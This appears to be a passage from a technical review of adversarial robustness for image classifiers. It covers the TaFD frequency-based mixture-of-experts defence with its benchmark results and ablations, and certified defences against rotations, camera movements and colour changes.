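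C ≤ g · u = g · (u − z) ≤ ‖g‖ ‖u − z‖

This holds for every z in V, including the one closest to u. Therefore

‖g‖ ≥ C / dist(u, V)

where dist(u, V) is the distance from u to the nearest point of V. If u lies partly along V, this distance is shorter than u itself, so the smallest possible gradient is longer than before. (If u lies entirely in V, no gradient can meet both conditions.)

Suppose u = (3, 4), V is the horizontal axis, and C = 1. The length of u is 5, so the shortest gradient is (0.12, 0.16), with length 0.20. Its horizontal part leaves the network sensitive to colour. Removing that sensitivity requires a gradient with no horizontal part. Since u is at distance 4 from the horizontal axis, the shortest such gradient is (0, 0.25), with length 0.25. A small pixel-space attack can then raise the loss 25% more than it could with the first gradient.

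Xie and colleagues state the theorem for every norm strictly between ℓ1 and ℓ∞, measuring g in the dual norm. The two inequalities also hold for ℓ∞.

The theorem shows that ignoring colour makes the gradient larger, but not that the increase is large. In the example, 36% of u's squared length lies along V. A uniform tint has three degrees of freedom among the 3,072 values of a CIFAR image. If u pointed in a random direction, about 0.1% of its squared length would typically lie along those three, and the gradient would grow by about 0.05%. The conflict matters only if the classes differ considerably in colour.

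The theorem also does not show that separate experts avoid the conflict. Near any given image, TaFD normally uses one expert and has one gradient, so the same trade-off applies. Experts can help only when an attack changes the image enough for TaFD to send it to a different expert.

### Sorting attacks by their spectra

Pixel, colour, warp and generative attacks form separate groups when sorted by frequency content, so Xie and colleagues use an image's spectrum to decide how to process it. During training, their method, TaFD, applies a Fourier transform to each attacked image and separates brightness from colour. It then measures how much energy brightness and colour each have at low, middle and high frequencies, and which hues dominate.

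For each type of attack, TaFD keeps a running average of these measurements. Every 50 training steps, it reduces each average to four numbers and groups similar attacks using k-means clustering. K-means may number the groups differently each time, so TaFD matches each new group to the old group it most resembles. The researchers chose six groups. The main test has seven attacks, so five get a group of their own and the other two share one. The clustering therefore does little more than assign one expert per attack.

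The defender won't know which type of attack is in use, so a small convolutional classifier learns to predict the group from the image alone. It trains only on attacked images, and clean images have no group of their own.

The predicted group controls special layers at the start of the network and at the start of each later stage. Each layer works as follows:

1. Apply a Fourier transform to the layer's input.
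2. Divide each frequency among the six experts using masks. The six shares add up to 1 at every frequency.
3. Transform each expert's share back and apply that expert's own convolution.
4. Keep only the output of the expert for the predicted group, and add it to the output of an ordinary convolution that all groups share.

TaFD builds each mask from ten smooth patterns instead of learning a separate value for every frequency, which reduces overfitting. During training, each image updates only the expert for its group. This prevents colour attacks and pixel-space attacks from making conflicting updates to the same expert, though both kinds of attack still share the rest of the network.

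### How much TaFD gained

Xie and colleagues tested TaFD against two ℓp attacks and five colour attacks. The ℓp budgets were 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2. ACE is the colour-curves attack. These are the results for a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100:

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ACE | Hue and saturation | Average of all seven attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 73.5% | 7.3% | 24.3% | 30.3% | 26.2% | 25.6% |
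| TRADES, extended to all the attacks | 77.2% | 6.6% | 18.0% | 29.3% | 25.9% | 25.6% |
| MNG | 71.7% | 4.7% | 16.4% | 30.3% | 25.3% | 22.6% |
| RAMP | 51.3% | 25.5% | 36.7% | 2.9% | 3.3% | 13.3% |
| TaFD | 76.9% | 13.6% | 33.8% | 37.4% | 33.4% | 31.9% |

RAMP had the highest accuracy against the ℓ∞ attack, equal to that of a network trained on that attack alone, but almost no accuracy against ACE. TaFD was more balanced, though its ℓ∞ accuracy was only about half of RAMP's. The average favours methods that resist colour changes, because five of the seven attacks are colour attacks. An attacker who can choose the attack would use ℓ∞ against TaFD, so its union accuracy is at most 13.6%, though this limit is lower for every other method in the table.

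In a second test, the researchers replaced four of the colour attacks with the stAdv warp and GPGD, which uses a generative model to search for natural-looking changes. The next table compares TaFD's average accuracy with that of the best other method in each setting. MobileViT-XS is a small network that combines convolutions with attention.

| Dataset and network | Pixel and colour attacks: TaFD / best other | With warps and generative changes: TaFD / best other |
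|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 60.2% / 54.7% | 53.6% / 47.9% |
| CIFAR-10, MobileViT-XS | 53.3% / 42.0% | 50.4% / 39.7% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 31.9% / 25.6% | 28.8% / 23.1% |
| CIFAR-100, MobileViT-XS | 26.6% / 17.9% | 24.7% / 19.5% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-34 | 12.2% / 14.1% | 14.4% / 8.9% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, MobileViT-XS | 17.1% / 11.5% | 11.9% / 7.6% |

The gain reported in the paper's abstract, about 11% over the strongest rival, is the largest gap in the table: 11.3 points on CIFAR-10 with MobileViT-XS. The average gap is about 6 points in both tests. On Tiny-ImageNet with a ResNet-34, TaFD did worse than MNG in the first test, mostly because of colour attacks. Against ACE, for example, MNG kept 13.7% accuracy and TaFD kept 5.8%.

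TaFD's gain against warps varied. With a ResNet-34, it kept 41.1% accuracy against stAdv on CIFAR-10 and 22.2% on CIFAR-100, compared with 40.6% and 20.5% for average training. With MobileViT-XS on CIFAR-10, it kept 38.4%, while the best other method kept 21.6%. The researchers did not test rotations or shifts. Engstrom and colleagues countered those by training on the worst of ten random versions of each image.

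Some of the results for rival defences look too low. RAMP's ℓ∞ accuracy with a ResNet-34 was 3.3% on CIFAR-10 but 25.5% on CIFAR-100, the harder dataset. Jiang and Singh's own RAMP paper reported 46.0% on CIFAR-10 with a smaller ResNet-18. They trained only on ℓp attacks, so the comparison isn't exact, but such erratic results suggest that tuning the rival defences better might narrow TaFD's lead.

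### Which parts of TaFD help

Removing one part at a time shows where the improvement comes from. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-34, the average accuracy over the seven attacks was:

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full TaFD | 31.9% |
| Separate mask value for every frequency | 30.3% |
| Experts without frequency masks | 29.4% |
| One path for all images | 26.0% |
| Groups not matched between rounds | 18.1% |

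With one path for all images, TaFD did about as well as average training, even though it still processed frequencies. Adding separate experts without frequency masks gained 3.4 points, and adding the masks gained another 2.5. More than half of the gain from the masks came from higher accuracy against the ℓ2 attack, which rose from 23.6% to 33.8%, while accuracy against the ℓ∞ attack fell slightly. Separate experts therefore matter at least as much as frequency processing inside the network, though TaFD still uses spectra to group the attacks.

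When groups could be renumbered between rounds, experts received conflicting training, and TaFD did worse than with no experts at all. Using two groups instead of one raised the average by 3.7 points. Six groups worked best, and seven did slightly worse. The extra experts increased training time from 49 to about 82 minutes but hardly changed memory use.

### Attacking the attack classifier

An attacker who knows how TaFD works might try to send an image to the wrong expert. Xie and colleagues tested this with an attack that aimed both to make the network misclassify the image and to make the attack classifier choose the wrong group. As they gave more weight to the second aim, the attack classifier's accuracy fell almost to zero for the ℓ∞ attack and ReColorAdv, but the network's robust accuracy didn't drop for any of the seven attacks.

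The researchers give two explanations. To fool the attack classifier, a perturbation has to resemble another type of attack, which the receiving expert has learned to handle. Two conflicting goals, fooling the classifier and causing misclassification, also leave the attack making less progress on the second. This second explanation makes the test less reassuring, because it means the adaptive attack was weaker than the ordinary one. An attacker could instead target one expert at a time, search for an image that is sent to that expert and fools it, and keep the best of the six results. Xie and colleagues tested only the combined objective.

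The main evaluation was also limited in its attacks and image sizes. The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks ran for 100 steps, but the others kept their training settings. Every attack was of a type that TaFD had trained on, so its accuracy against unfamiliar attacks, or mixtures such as a warp with added noise, is unknown. All images, including those from Tiny-ImageNet, were 32 × 32 pixels, so they held at most 16 cycles along each axis. A 224 × 224 photograph can hold seven times as many, and attacks on it may not separate in the same way.

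### Certificates for rotations and shifts

Certified defences prove that no change within a stated range can alter the prediction for a given image, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the strength of the attacks used in testing. Testing many rotation angles isn't enough for a proof, since an angle between two tested ones might still cause an error.

Suppose a pixel has the value 100 in the middle of a one-degree range of rotation and changes by at most 20 levels per degree. Its value then stays between 90 and 110 throughout the range. If we cut the range into ten equal pieces, the pixel stays within one level of its value at the middle of each piece. A verifier uses these limits to compute bounds on the output of each layer of the network. It certifies the image if the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class.

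Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, made this much faster. Their method, Super-DeepG, samples some angles and draws one sloping line below each pixel's values and one above. It then moves the lines apart far enough to cover all the angles between the samples. Calculating this for all pixels in parallel on a graphics processor gives these results on 100 test images per dataset:

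| Dataset and change | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Seconds per image | Seconds with the older DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation up to 30° either way | 98% | 98% | 0.40 | 211 |
| MNIST, shifts up to 1 pixel | 99% | 98% | 1.34 | 461 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° either way | 74% | 65% | 1.90 | 2,390 |

DeepG ran on an ordinary processor, so part of the speed-up comes from the hardware. Cutting the range into smaller pieces also allows more images to be certified. On MNIST, Super-DeepG certified 86% of images with six-degree pieces and 98% with one-degree pieces.

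Larger and more varied images are harder to certify. For rotations of up to 5 degrees on Tiny-ImageNet, Super-DeepG certified 18% of images on a network without special geometric training, taking 3.73 seconds per image. Each certificate in these tests covers only one kind of change. The network could still misclassify an image certified against rotation if someone both rotates and shifts it, as Engstrom and colleagues did.

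Three-dimensional camera movements are even harder to certify against. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) certified CIFAR-10 networks in 69% of cases when the camera rolled by up to 5 degrees, but in only 10% when it pitched and 7% when it yawed by the same amount. It certified none of the cases on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, for any of the six camera movements. These failures don't prove that an attack exists in each case, because the bounds may be too loose and 178 verification runs reached their time limit.

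### Certificates from random voting

Randomized smoothing can give certificates for larger networks because it doesn't need to analyse their layers. It classifies many copies of an image with random noise added and takes the most common answer. *Position* (2025) gives the radius within which an added perturbation cannot change that answer:

r = (σ / 2) · [ Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) ]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ is a lower bound on the probability of the most common class, p₂ is an upper bound on that of the second most common, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the ℓ2 radius is 0.32.

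That radius is of little use against a colour or brightness change, because brightening every value of a CIFAR image equally would reach it after about 1.5 levels out of 255. *TSS* (2020) therefore applies random versions of the transformation itself instead of adding noise to the pixels. If each copy has a random brightness shift with the same standard deviation of 0.25, the same probabilities guarantee the answer for brightness changes of up to 0.32 of the full range, or about 82 levels (ignoring values that hit pure black or white). The same approach can cover other colour changes that the defender can describe with a few numbers.

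The proof needs an additional correction for rotations, because each turn blends neighbouring pixel values. Turning a picture by 10 degrees and then by 5 therefore does not give exactly the same pixels as turning it by 15.

Smoothing must run the network on many copies of every image, and its guarantee holds only at a chosen level of confidence. Cohen and colleagues rejected it for aircraft runway detection because they require a guarantee with no chance of error. Their own method covers rotation, scaling, shearing and shifts, but not colour. *Position* argues more generally that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure. A certificate for rotations of up to 10 degrees gives no protection against an attacker who rotates the image by 11 degrees or tints it green.
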